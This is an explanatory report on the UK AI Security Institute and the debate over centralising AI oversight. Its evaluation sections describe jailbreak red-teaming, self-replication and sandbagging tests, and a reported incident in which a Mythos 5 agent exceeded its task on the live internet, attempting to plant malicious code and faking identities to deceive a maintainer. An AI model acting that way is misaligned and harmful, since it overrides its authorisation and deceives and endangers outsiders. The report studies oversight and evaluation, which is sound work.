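# The UK AI Security Institute's role in regulation, and whether AI oversight should be centralised or diffuse

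## The AI Security Institute and the division of AI oversight in Britain

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the British government. Its staff test the most capable AI models, often before release, and advise ministers on the risks they find. The institute cannot fine anyone, stop a release or make a company hand over a model. Britain has no general AI Act and no AI regulator. The bodies that regulate medicines, finance, communications and personal data apply their existing powers when someone uses AI in their field. Each company, hospital or council decides for itself whether to use AI.

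In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a single AI regulator in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*. In November a House of Commons committee called for an AI Safety and Security Bill, as the Society for Computers & Law reported in *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Other people would leave the rules with existing regulators, or would give workers, patients and local organisations more say. They disagree about how far Britain should centralise AI oversight, and the argument is hard to follow without knowing who does what now.

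A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable available at the time, such as the newest versions of Claude, GPT or Gemini. The developer is the company that builds the model, and the deployer is whoever uses it in a product, service or workplace. If a bank builds a customer assistant on an OpenAI model, OpenAI is the developer and the bank is the deployer.

### From taskforce to Cabinet Office

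AISI began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced in April 2023, about five months after the release of ChatGPT. (A foundation model is trained on very large amounts of data so that it can serve many purposes.) A month earlier, the government had published a white paper on AI regulation. According to the Institute for Government's October 2023 explainer, *Artificial intelligence*, the white paper proposed that ministers set out principles, without putting them into law, and that existing regulators apply them in their own fields. So almost from the start, Britain divided the work between regulators, who would oversee the uses of AI, and a small central team, which would study the models.

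By the autumn ministers had renamed the team the Frontier AI Taskforce. It worked in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), in close contact with the data scientists at No 10. In November 2023 Sunak hosted the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and the government turned the taskforce into a permanent body, the AI Safety Institute.

Ministers set out its job in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). The mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI". The institute would evaluate advanced models, carry out basic safety research, and pass information between companies, governments, academics and the public. Its early evaluations would cover four areas:

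- capabilities that criminals or hostile states could misuse, for instance in cyber-attacks or in making weapons;
- harms to society, including biased outputs, manipulation and effects on democracy;
- the strength of the safeguards that developers build around their models;
- the risk that people lose control of a system that deceives its operators or copies itself.

The case for testing AI models inside government was partly practical. The companies that made the most advanced models did most of the testing themselves, and outsiders could not verify the results. Tests that involve national security also need secret knowledge that only governments hold.

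The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote that the institute "is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation". AISI would not declare any system safe or take any responsibility for decisions to release one. These limits still apply three years later.

A Labour government took office in July 2024. On 14 February 2025 its technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that the new name better matched a focus on serious risks with security implications. His examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, a narrower set than the 2023 list, which included bias and discrimination. In a written statement to Parliament, Kyle linked the change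 to national security and to protecting citizens from crime.

The largest change came in July 2026, when Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister on the 20th and broke up DSIT within two days. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) lists where DSIT's responsibilities went. Science and innovation joined the business department, which became the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Telecoms, online safety and the Government Digital Service went to the culture department. The Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government, took over AISI and responsibility for AI strategy and the use of AI in the public sector. Whether the institute gained or lost by the move is still disputed.

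Burnham also set up an AI Taskforce in a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet to drive the government's overall AI strategy. It is unrelated to the taskforce of 2023. Kanishka Narayan became the first British AI minister to attend Cabinet, according to The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*. *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to him from MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, addresses him as a minister in both the Cabinet Office and the business department. On 30 November Burnham added a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, as IBTimes UK reported in *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

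No Act of Parliament has ever established the institute or set out its duties or powers. Under DSIT it was a directorate, meaning a division of the department. Ministers created, renamed and moved it without legislation, and a later government could close it the same way.

### Leadership, staff and money

The institute's chair is Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who also led the 2023 taskforce. Its director is Henry de Zoete (Business and Trade Committee, 2026). Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ, was interim director before him. Geoffrey Irving is chief scientist and Chris Summerfield is research director. Between them, they have led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

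Jade Leung left two full-time jobs at the end of September, as the institute's chief technology officer and as the prime minister's adviser on AI. She became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The Cabinet Office said the prime minister would get a new adviser "in due course" but named no new chief technology officer.

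The AI Security Institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, as well as policy, operations and strategy teams. But a May 2026 New York Times report, republished by The Indian Express as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, put the whole workforce at roughly 100. The institute is better placed to count its own staff, so the total is probably well above 100.

The AI Security Institute puts its funding at £66 million per financial year. It also has priority access to publicly funded computing worth more than £1.5 billion, and it can give over £15 million in grants to outside researchers. In the Spending Review of June 2025, which set departments' budgets for several years, the government allotted the Institute £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. At £66 million a year, that would last a little over three and a half years. The Institute's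 American counterpart gets about $10 million a year, according to Mint's *AI oversight*.

In October 2026 news outlets reported a further £120 million for the AI Security Institute. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), dated 24 October, confirms the figure, promising "an additional £120 million investment in the AI Security Institute" for testing, research and technical standards. Professional Security's *Budget comments* records that the chancellor, John Healey, repeated the figure in the Budget. The Treasury did not say what period the money covers. If the institute gets it all in one year, its budget for that year nearly triples. If the money is spread evenly over four years, it adds £30 million a year, a bit less than half of the present budget. Quoting a new annual figure would be premature until the government publishes a timetable.

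The New York Times wrote in May that the institute had £360 million of government money behind it. That figure cannot include the money that the Treasury announced in October, although £240 million plus £120 million also makes £360 million.

The Budget paid for other new bodies, so Britain's central government now has more than one institution working on AI. One of them is a £40 million National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own and go beyond what anyone authorised.

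### Who regulates AI in use

Five regulators handle most AI oversight in Britain. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law, which applies whenever someone trains or runs an AI system on personal data. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises banks, insurers and other financial firms, including their use of AI to score borrowers or handle claims, and offers firms a "digital sandbox" for testing new products. Ofcom regulates broadcasting and telecoms and, under the Online Safety Act 2023, how online services deal with illegal content and protect children. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces competition and consumer law and has studied the market for foundation models since 2023. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medicines and medical devices, which include some software, such as programs that read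 scans to help diagnose cancer. All except the MHRA belong to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, through which they coordinate.

Ministers call this regulation "at the point of use" and have steadily defended it. In July 2025 the minister Feryal Clark was asked in Parliament whether the government planned to give AISI statutory powers. Clark (2025) replied in the written answer *AI Security Institute* that most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use and that the existing expert regulators were best placed to do it. Narayan (2026) took the same position in the written answer *Artificial Intelligence* in April 2026, when asked about compulsory safety assessments, and described AISI's role as building an evidence base for government. By August he sounded more open, telling Reuters that he would look at regulation to force testing before deployment if it came to seem the right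 tool, as ITPro reported in *Reports*.

British law therefore applies mostly after an AI system has been built. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that the laws which could cover AI apply mainly when someone deploys a system, so responsibility falls on users more than on designers. Regulators have no power to test a system before its release, or to prevent the release if they think the risk is unacceptable. The ICO is a partial exception, because developers process personal data when they train models. It told Reuters in August 2026 that it regularly engages with OpenAI and Anthropic as part of its supervision, but its remit is data protection and does not cover whether a model could help somebody make a pathogen.

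AISI does look at that question, but it depends on the companies' consent. It gets models before release under voluntary agreements with the major developers, as The Indian Express explained in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. No law requires this access, so a developer can withdraw it. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a paper on the history of British AI policy, describes how successive governments had existing regulators govern the use of AI and set up an institute to monitor frontier AI but, unlike the EU, refrained from regulating how companies develop frontier models.

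### Six tasks under one word

"Oversight" covers at least six jobs, and people who argue about it often have different ones in mind. To separate them, suppose a hospital is thinking of buying a tool that listens to consultations and drafts the doctor's notes, and that the tool runs on a frontier model.

*Problem definition* means deciding which harms count, whose they are and which deserve attention first. With the note-taking tool, the worry could be a wrong dose in a patient's record, recordings leaving the hospital, the effect on medical secretaries' jobs, or the chance that the underlying model would help a terrorist. The choice determines which experts get involved and what they measure.

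*Evaluation* means finding out what a system can do and how well its safeguards hold. When testers do this before release, it is called pre-deployment evaluation. AISI's scientists might test the frontier model for dangerous biological knowledge. Counting how often the finished tool leaves an allergy out of the notes is also evaluation, but it needs clinicians. *Assurance* means that someone other than the developer checks that claims about an AI system are true.

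*Advising* means telling decision-makers what the evidence suggests they should do. They remain free to ignore it.

*Making rules* means setting binding requirements. Parliament sets them in Acts, ministers in regulations under those Acts, and regulators in codes and licence conditions where an Act allows it.

*Enforcing* means investigating breaches and acting on them. If the tool leaked recordings, the ICO could fine the organisation responsible. If it counted as a medical device and proved unsafe, the MHRA could take it off the market.

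The hospital makes the *adoption decision*, which covers whether to use the tool, in which clinics and on what conditions, such as requiring a doctor to read every note before signing it.

| Task | Who does it in Britain, December 2026 | One body or many? |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the problem | Ministers, for national strategy; AISI, in choosing what to research; each regulator, in its own field | Several |
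| Evaluating models | Developers, on their own models; AISI, for frontier models and by agreement | Few |
| Advising | AISI and the AI Taskforce, to ministers; regulators, to the firms they supervise | Several |
| Making rules | Parliament and ministers; sector regulators under existing Acts | Many |
| Enforcing | ICO, FCA, Ofcom, CMA, MHRA and others, mostly once AI is in use | Many |
| Deciding on adoption | Every company, public body and individual user; the Cabinet Office takes the lead for the Civil Service | Very many |

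Developers decide whether to release a frontier model, and in practice they both write and enforce the rules for release. The table lists no public body for this important decision. The November committee heard that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them, according to the Society for Computers & Law.

AISI's advice may also soon become harder to distinguish from rule-making. Part of the new £120 million is for technical standards, and AISI is due to publish proposals for international ones before the next G20 meeting in Miami, IBTimes UK reported. A technical standard is advice while compliance is optional, but once a regulator or minister makes it a condition of doing business, the people who drafted it have in effect written a rule, whatever their formal powers.

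### Centralised and diffuse oversight

Oversight is centralised when one national body evaluates AI, advises on it or makes rules for it across all sectors, and diffuse when many regulators, organisations and affected groups share those tasks. A country can centralise some tasks and spread out others, as Britain already does. The AI Security Institute does nearly all of the government's testing of frontier models, while many regulators share enforcement and nearly everyone has a part in adoption.

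A single reform can centralise some parts of AI oversight and divide others. In July 2026 Burnham brought AI strategy, AISI and the drive for AI in the Civil Service together in the Cabinet Office, but he also split up the department that had been responsible for AI policy, online safety and science. An official who wants to deal with a chatbot that harms children may now need the culture department for online safety and the Cabinet Office for AISI's expertise.

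Several tasks can be centralised without all going to the same people. Under the November committee's plan, ministers would decide how much risk society should accept, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and a new regulator would enforce the requirements. All three would act for the whole country, but none could do another's job.

Each of the main positions in the British debate starts from a different row of the table. Supporters of a stronger national institute want to change evaluation by turning AISI's voluntary access into a legal right. People who want a separate AI regulator are mainly concerned with making and enforcing rules. Those who trust the sector regulators would leave both tasks where they are and give the regulators more skill and money. A fourth group cares most about problem definition and adoption, and wants many more people to take part in both, including those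 who will work with AI systems or live with the results.

Many proposals for centralised and diffuse oversight are compatible. A nurse who wants a vote on her hospital's note-taking tool has no reason to object if AISI gains the right to test the underlying model. The proposals conflict when the body that runs the tests also decides, through its choice of tests, which harms the country takes seriously, or when a hospital treats a good result from a national laboratory as a reason not to run its own checks.

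## How the institute tests models and advises government

AISI cannot test every model that companies release. According to its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), it looks for the models most likely to have dangerous capabilities, judging by how much computing power the developer used in training and how widely available the model will be. In practice, it tests models that seem likely to match or beat the best ones already on the market.

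AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, is the fullest public account of what happens next. Some details have probably changed since then, but later publications from the institute and the companies fit the same outline.

### From access to release

AISI needs a developer's consent to test a model before release. Governments and leading AI companies agreed at the Bletchley summit to work together on testing new models, and by February 2024 AISI had begun testing some of them before release. On 8 July 2026 Narayan told Parliament that the institute had early access to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

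Staff do much of the work before the model arrives. They map out how a model could contribute to a particular harm, for instance by helping an inexperienced criminal break into a company's network, and design tests for the steps along the way. Then they write the experimental plan and a draft of the report, including the kind of headline claims they expect to make. Research directors and outside advisers review the drafts. AISI calls this preregistration, a term from medical research, where scientists fix the plan of a trial before they see any data. Preregistration saves time when a release is close and makes it harder to pick a method afterwards to suit the results.

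The developer gives AISI access through an API, a connection that lets the testers' software send requests to the model, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. But AISI asks for much more than an ordinary customer gets. It wants the version the company plans to release and a "helpful-only" version, which follows instructions without refusing harmful ones. Testers need the second version because when a model refuses a question about pathogens, they cannot tell whether it could have answered. AISI also wants to switch safeguards on and off, to fine-tune the model (train it further on a specific task), and to discuss the company's own test results with its engineers. To keep its questions secret, AISI may ask the company not to log the tests.

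AISI does not always get all of this. The Trends Report says that AISI often had no access to fine-tuning and might therefore underestimate what models can do.

The time needed depends on what the testers find. In 2024 AISI described three levels of testing:

- *Light* tests run automatically and cover many areas. They take a few days, or one to two weeks including checks and the report.
- *Standard* tests take one to two weeks and add manual work, such as inventing new attacks on the safeguards. Staff run them when the light tests suggest that a model has become more capable in a dangerous area.
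- *Elevated* tests take several weeks and can include trials with human participants. AISI keeps them for big jumps in capability or worrying results from the standard tests.

AISI described these levels as an ideal it was still working towards. If a company plans to release a model in ten days, AISI doesn't have time to run the elevated tests, so it was considering doing most of its testing on earlier, similar versions of a model.

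The institute aims to report its results to the developer before release. It does not reveal its full methods or guarantee that its feedback is accurate. The developer then decides whether to release the model. Narayan could not force developers to withhold a model, but in an October 2026 speech he told them that "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system", according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

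The public sees only some of the results. AISI keeps the details of its methods confidential to prevent anyone from manipulating the tests, and it withholds commercially sensitive and national security material. In late 2024 it published joint reports with its American counterpart on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. But until December 2025 it mostly shared its results inside government and with AI companies, according to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The Trends Report drew on tests of more than 30 models but did not match scores to named models. The institute's 2026 cyber reports name the models, which makes them more useful to outsiders.

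### How the tests work

AISI's cheapest method uses a set of open-ended questions it has written, more than 280 on chemistry and as many on biology, covering topics such as experiment design and laboratory technique. Another AI model marks the answers using experts' marking schemes, and staff calibrate its marks against those of human experts. People with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. In 2022 the best models scored about 40% lower than the biology experts. By 2025 they scored about 60% higher than the experts, which works out at roughly 61% of the available marks.

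A good exam score does not prove that a model could help someone in a laboratory, and AISI warns against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone. So it also sets models longer tasks, such as writing complete instructions for an experiment. Graders score the instructions out of ten, and a score below five means an essential part is missing. AISI first saw models pass that mark in late 2024, and it had people try some of the instructions in a laboratory to check the scores.

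Agent tasks test what a model can do when it has tools and can take many steps on its own. To test cyber skills, AISI mainly uses "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must break into a computer system and find hidden text. It also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of several computers where an attack takes dozens of steps.

AISI also uses agent tasks to study loss of control. Its RepliBench tests cover skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet without permission, such as buying computing power or passing an identity check. On 11 of these tasks, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were best at early steps such as getting money and computing power, and worse at installing themselves on new machines and staying there. The tasks are simplified, so AISI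 thought models were unlikely to manage the whole sequence in the real world.

A model could also hide its abilities by underperforming on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for models that reasoned about doing this and found none. In a few cases, a model noticed that it was being tested and behaved differently. AISI acknowledged that its monitors could have missed better-hidden sandbagging.

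In expert red-teaming, specialists act as attackers. They may work through a set scenario, such as the stages of a particular crime, or give the model a broad goal and see how far it gets. AISI also uses red-teaming to look for jailbreaks, which get a model to answer requests it should refuse. A universal jailbreak works on many different harmful requests.

By December 2025 AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, but the effort needed varied widely. AISI compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests related to biological weapons and similar misuse. An expert broke the older one in ten minutes using a publicly known weakness, while the newer one took more than seven hours and a new technique. Across models, AISI found almost no link between a model's capability and its resistance to attack. Resistance seemed to depend mainly on how much work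 the company had put into its defences, which is a good reason to test safeguards separately from capability.

Trials with people come closest to the question that ministers care about, which is whether a model would help someone do something dangerous that they could not otherwise do. AISI asked people without the relevant expertise to write instructions for recovering a virus in a laboratory. One group used frontier models and another had only the internet. The odds of producing workable instructions were 4.7 times as high in the AI group, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.9. (Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, odds 4.7 times as high would mean that about 54% of the AI group did.)

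That trial tested how well people could write a plan, which is easier than carrying one out. In other internal studies, AISI found that novices with access to a model could succeed at difficult laboratory tasks, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Heavier use may not have caused their success, because the keenest participants may have both asked more questions and worked more carefully.

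The institute does some work outside these security topics. Its survey of 2,028 people in Britain found that a third had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the previous year. But when testers have only a week or two before a release, they mostly check whether the model can help with weapons or hacking, whether its safeguards are weak, and whether there are signs that people could lose control of AI.

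### Inspect

AISI writes its tests in Inspect, a software framework it built and released as open source in 2024. A tester specifies a set of tasks, the model's instructions and tools, and a way to mark the results. Inspect then sends the tasks to the model, runs the tools the model calls, and records and scores what happens. It can handle long conversations and use one model to mark another's work. The tester can run the same test on another model with few changes, which makes the results easier to compare.

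Anyone can use Inspect for free. METR, an American non-profit that also evaluates frontier models, moved its tests to Inspect from its own software. AISI has added dozens of ready-made tests, tools for isolating agents from the rest of a computer system, and tools for searching the long records that agents produce. University researchers or a regulator could use all of these without asking the institute. But outsiders cannot repeat the institute's confidential tests, so they have the most trouble checking its results on the gravest risks.

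### Results from 2026

The institute's most detailed recent results are about hacking. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. The model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested it on a cyber range called The Last Ones, where taking over a company's network requires 32 steps and, AISI estimates, would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

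In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reported results for a newer version of Mythos Preview. This version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, but with so few attempts, the difference between the two models may be partly luck. Even so, the results suggest that one test of a model may not stay accurate, because the developer can keep improving the model under the same name.

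Neither range had security staff or defensive software, and the attacker started with access to the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly protected networks once it was inside, but said it did not know whether the model could break into well-defended ones.

AISI also tracks how quickly these skills are improving. It estimates how long each task in a set of narrower cyber tasks would take a human expert, then works out the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length models could handle was doubling every eight months, or growing almost threefold a year. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted.

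The exact rate is uncertain, partly because only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI needs harder tests and is building ranges with active defences.

In July 2026, AISI tested AI agents on a hacking challenge with open internet access. The developers' filters against cyber misuse were off so that testers could see the models' full capabilities. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

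Nine of the ten runs involved Mythos 5, so about a fifth of its 43 runs went out of bounds. That rate would be a poor guide to how often the model does this elsewhere, because later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind, so the runs were not fully independent, and some instructions wrongly implied that the task had no legitimate solution. AISI accepted some of the blame because nobody was monitoring the runs live and the agents had no explicit instruction to leave outsiders alone. It now requires staff to justify giving a model internet access and is adding live monitoring.

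The institute then designed a test based on the accident. In September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

In July, AISI also found that the recent open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, so no company can enforce safeguards on it. When AISI finds a dangerous skill in a closed model, the government may therefore have about half a year to prepare before people can get an open-weight model with a similar skill.

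### Fixes by developers

The best evidence that AISI's findings lead to changes comes from the developers. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes how, in May 2025, AISI began attacking the safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological misuse. OpenAI gave the testers helpful-only models, its internal policy on what counts as misuse, and unreleased versions of its safeguards. It also let them read the reasoning of the AI models that monitor conversations, and turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts, which would otherwise have kept locking them out.

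The two teams met about once a week. AISI would find a way past the safeguards, OpenAI would strengthen them, and AISI would try again. This continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, and AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of vulnerabilities. OpenAI responded by changing its products and how it enforced its policies, and by retraining some of its monitoring models. These changes included fixing settings that had let harmful content through unchecked.

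By the end, AISI judged the safeguards substantially stronger. Its testers could still find universal jailbreaks, but only with sophisticated methods that set off so many warnings that an ordinary user would probably have lost their account.

Anthropic made a bigger change. Its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how testers from AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found a universal jailbreak that the company's detection methods missed. Anthropic decided that blocking this one attack would not be enough, so it redesigned the structure of its safeguards to deal with the whole class of such attacks.

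The companies have an interest in appearing responsible, but their accounts are credible because they admit to specific weaknesses and the governments involved have backed them up. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both companies gave it in-depth access, and NIST, the US standards agency that CAISI belongs to, noted "concrete security improvements" at both.

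It is harder to say how much safer the products became, because neither company published the share of attacks that succeeded before and after the fixes. OpenAI's safeguards also went through more than 5,000 hours of other testing, so AISI can take credit for particular repairs but not for the whole improvement. Neither company reported delaying or cancelling a release because of AISI's findings.

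### Advice to government and regulators

On cyber-attacks, AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that helps organisations protect themselves. AISI measures what the models can do, and the NCSC turns the findings into advice. When AISI published its Mythos Preview results, it urged organisations to install security updates, control access and keep proper logs, and pointed them to the NCSC's Cyber Essentials scheme. The two bodies also wrote guidance on how defenders can use frontier AI themselves. The advice is public, but AISI's reports do not show how many organisations acted on it.

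The route to ministers is shorter and much less visible. While Jade Leung held her earlier jobs at AISI and as the prime minister's adviser, she could report a worrying result directly to No 10. She still links the institute to the AI Taskforce. Briefings to ministers are private, so outsiders have to infer their effect from what the government does next.

The government's announcements on 12 October 2026 show how uncertain such inferences are. The Cabinet Office said ministers would consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and related rules to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services from AI systems that escape human control. They would also look at how organisations could report near misses. AISI and the NCSC were already working on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents.

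All this came about eleven weeks after AISI's own agents had attacked a real software project, and fits the lessons the institute drew. But OpenAI and Anthropic had reported similar incidents of their own that summer, and the government did not say which evidence had persuaded it. AISI's findings probably helped, but nobody outside government can tell whether ministers would have done the same without them.

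Advice to regulators has left the least public evidence. In 2023 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology promised the institute would share its findings with regulators. Yet none of the titles and summaries on AISI's blog from February 2024 to late October 2026 mentions the ICO, FCA, Ofcom, CMA or MHRA. They mention joint work with the NCSC, foreign governments and several AI companies, and a pilot study with the government's Future of Work Unit on how much AI speeds up common office tasks.

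AISI may well advise the regulators in private. If it does, a hospital considering an AI note-taking tool cannot know whether the MHRA has seen the institute's results for the model the tool uses.

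## The case for one national institute with a legal right to test models

The case for giving AISI legal powers depends on two claims: that one national team tests AI models better than several smaller ones would, and that this team needs those powers because companies can withdraw the access they now give by agreement. In AISI's 2023 founding document, the government accepted only the first claim. It made a central body responsible for testing advanced models but gave it no power over the companies.

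### One team or several

Few people can do this work. To find out whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, a team needs people who know how laboratories work, people who can get past the model's safeguards, and people who can design a fair experiment. Existing regulators mostly lack them. *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint paper by the Tony Blair Institute and academics from Oxford and Cambridge, found that many regulators were short of money, powers and technical knowledge of AI. If five of them each built a testing team, they would compete with one another and with AI companies for the same specialists.

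Separate teams would also repeat one another's work. As an invented example, suppose five regulators each want to know about the same ten models a year, and a good test takes ten person-weeks per model. Working separately, they need 5 × 10 × 10 = 500 person-weeks. If they all want to know exactly the same things, one institute can test each model once, which takes 10 × 10 = 100 person-weeks. Each regulator must still read the results and work out what they mean for its own field. At two person-weeks per model, that adds 5 × 10 × 2 = 100, so the total is 200 person-weeks and sharing saves 60% of the work.

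In practice, regulators want to know different things. If only half of each test is useful to everyone, the institute does 50 person-weeks of shared testing, the regulators do 250 of their own, and reading the results still takes 100 person-weeks.

| Part of each test that all five regulators need (invented figures) | Separate teams, person-weeks | One institute plus regulators' own work, person-weeks | Saving |
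|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 500 | 200 | 60% |
| Half | 500 | 400 | 20% |
| A quarter | 500 | 500 | None |

The argument about duplication is strong for dangers that are the same whoever uses the model, such as help with pathogens or hacking. It is weak for tests that only one regulator needs, such as a health regulator's check on whether a note-taking tool leaves out patients' allergies. Britain's sector regulators do not each run a frontier testing team today, so a central institute would prevent future duplication but save little money now.

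Secrecy is another reason to have one team. To judge whether a model's answer would help an attacker, testers need to know which steps attackers find hard, and governments keep that knowledge classified. Baroness Lloyd of Effra told the Lords in November 2025 that AISI works closely with the NCSC and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025). Ministers could share the same secrets with five regulators, but each extra team would make a leak more likely. This argument supports central testing only for weapons and cyber-attacks, because checking whether a model treats loan applicants unfairly doesn't require a security clearance.

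Frontier models also enter many sectors at the same time. A hospital's note-taking tool and a bank's customer assistant may run on the same model, and both may change within days when the developer updates it. If the update makes the model easier to trick, the MHRA might see a faulty medical product and the FCA a faulty banking product, without either regulator noticing that the fault is the same. A central team can examine the model before the hospital or the bank gets it.

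The Tony Blair Institute suggested that AISI's access, tools and information could serve other regulators as "a sort of common regulatory capacity". That would require AISI to tell them what it finds, so the paper proposed giving it a mandate to share information with regulators and the public, with protection for trade secrets. This may be the most useful part of the proposal, because there is so little public evidence that AISI advises regulators now.

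Developers have their own reasons to prefer one tester. AISI asks for some of what they guard most closely, including versions of a model that refuse no requests. According to the Tony Blair Institute, developers worry that having to open their models to several countries would lead to espionage and leaks, and several agencies in one country would raise the same worry. In the invented example, five regulators working alone would need 50 special access arrangements a year, while a single institute would need 10.

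A single institute also lets ministers negotiate access to models for one body, whereas five regulators could hardly each run their own campaign for it. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told Parliament on 12 October that the government had spent several weeks working with the companies and the US government to keep AISI's pre-release access to the most powerful models. The effort ran from a meeting of AI developers hosted by the King at Dumfries House in Scotland to talks at the UN General Assembly in New York. AISI was by then testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

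Finally, results from one team are easier to compare. Readers can compare AISI's scores for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 because both models attacked the same simulated network. If two regulators had each built their own network, a difference in scores might have come from the networks rather than the models. AISI's estimates of how fast models' hacking skills improve depend even more on using the same tasks over time.

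The drawback of a common method is that any mistake in it affects every result. Supporters can reply that a country can have one main tester without forbidding others, and that universities and companies can run rival tests with Inspect, the software AISI gives away.

Another argument is that AISI already exists. Soon after its founding, a minister told MPs that the EU's AI Office would not be fully functional for two to three years, while the British institute was "in a position to evaluate models now", according to evidence published by UK Parliament. A new testing body would either take years to catch up or hire away AISI's staff.

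### From agreement to legal right

AISI does most of this without a law, so the case for legal powers depends on what voluntary access leaves out.

Developers decide how much access AISI gets to a model, and when. As a result, AISI has often had to test models without fine-tuning them, and late access can rule out its longest tests. A law could set a minimum notice period and list the model versions that companies must provide.

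A law would also cover companies that would rather not take part. Under a voluntary system, a company that cooperates spends staff time on the tests and may have to fix any problems before release, while a rival that doesn't take part avoids both. The Tony Blair Institute added that companies in other industries have often ignored voluntary codes when nobody monitored or enforced them.

The public seems to want the state to have more power over AI. In a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 88% of people in Britain thought the government should be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed a serious risk, according to The Guardian's *UK ministers delay AI regulation amid plans for more ‘comprehensive’ bill* (2025). That finding supports state powers in general, but it does not show which body people would want to hold them.

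The Tony Blair Institute made the most detailed proposal for AISI. It wanted an Act to establish AISI as "an independent, technical and non-regulatory arm’s-length body", meaning a public body that ministers fund but do not run day to day. AISI would have "operational freedom and limited political control". Companies would have binding duties to manage and report risks, based on their existing voluntary promises. AISI would check whether they complied and publish the results, but would not punish anyone.

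The paper took as its model the National Data Guardian, who advises on the use of patients' data. The Guardian is independent of the health department by law and issues guidance, while the ICO holds the regulatory powers. The paper cited the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation as a cautionary example. The Centre was a government body that was meant to become independent but never did, which made it less effective, according to the paper.

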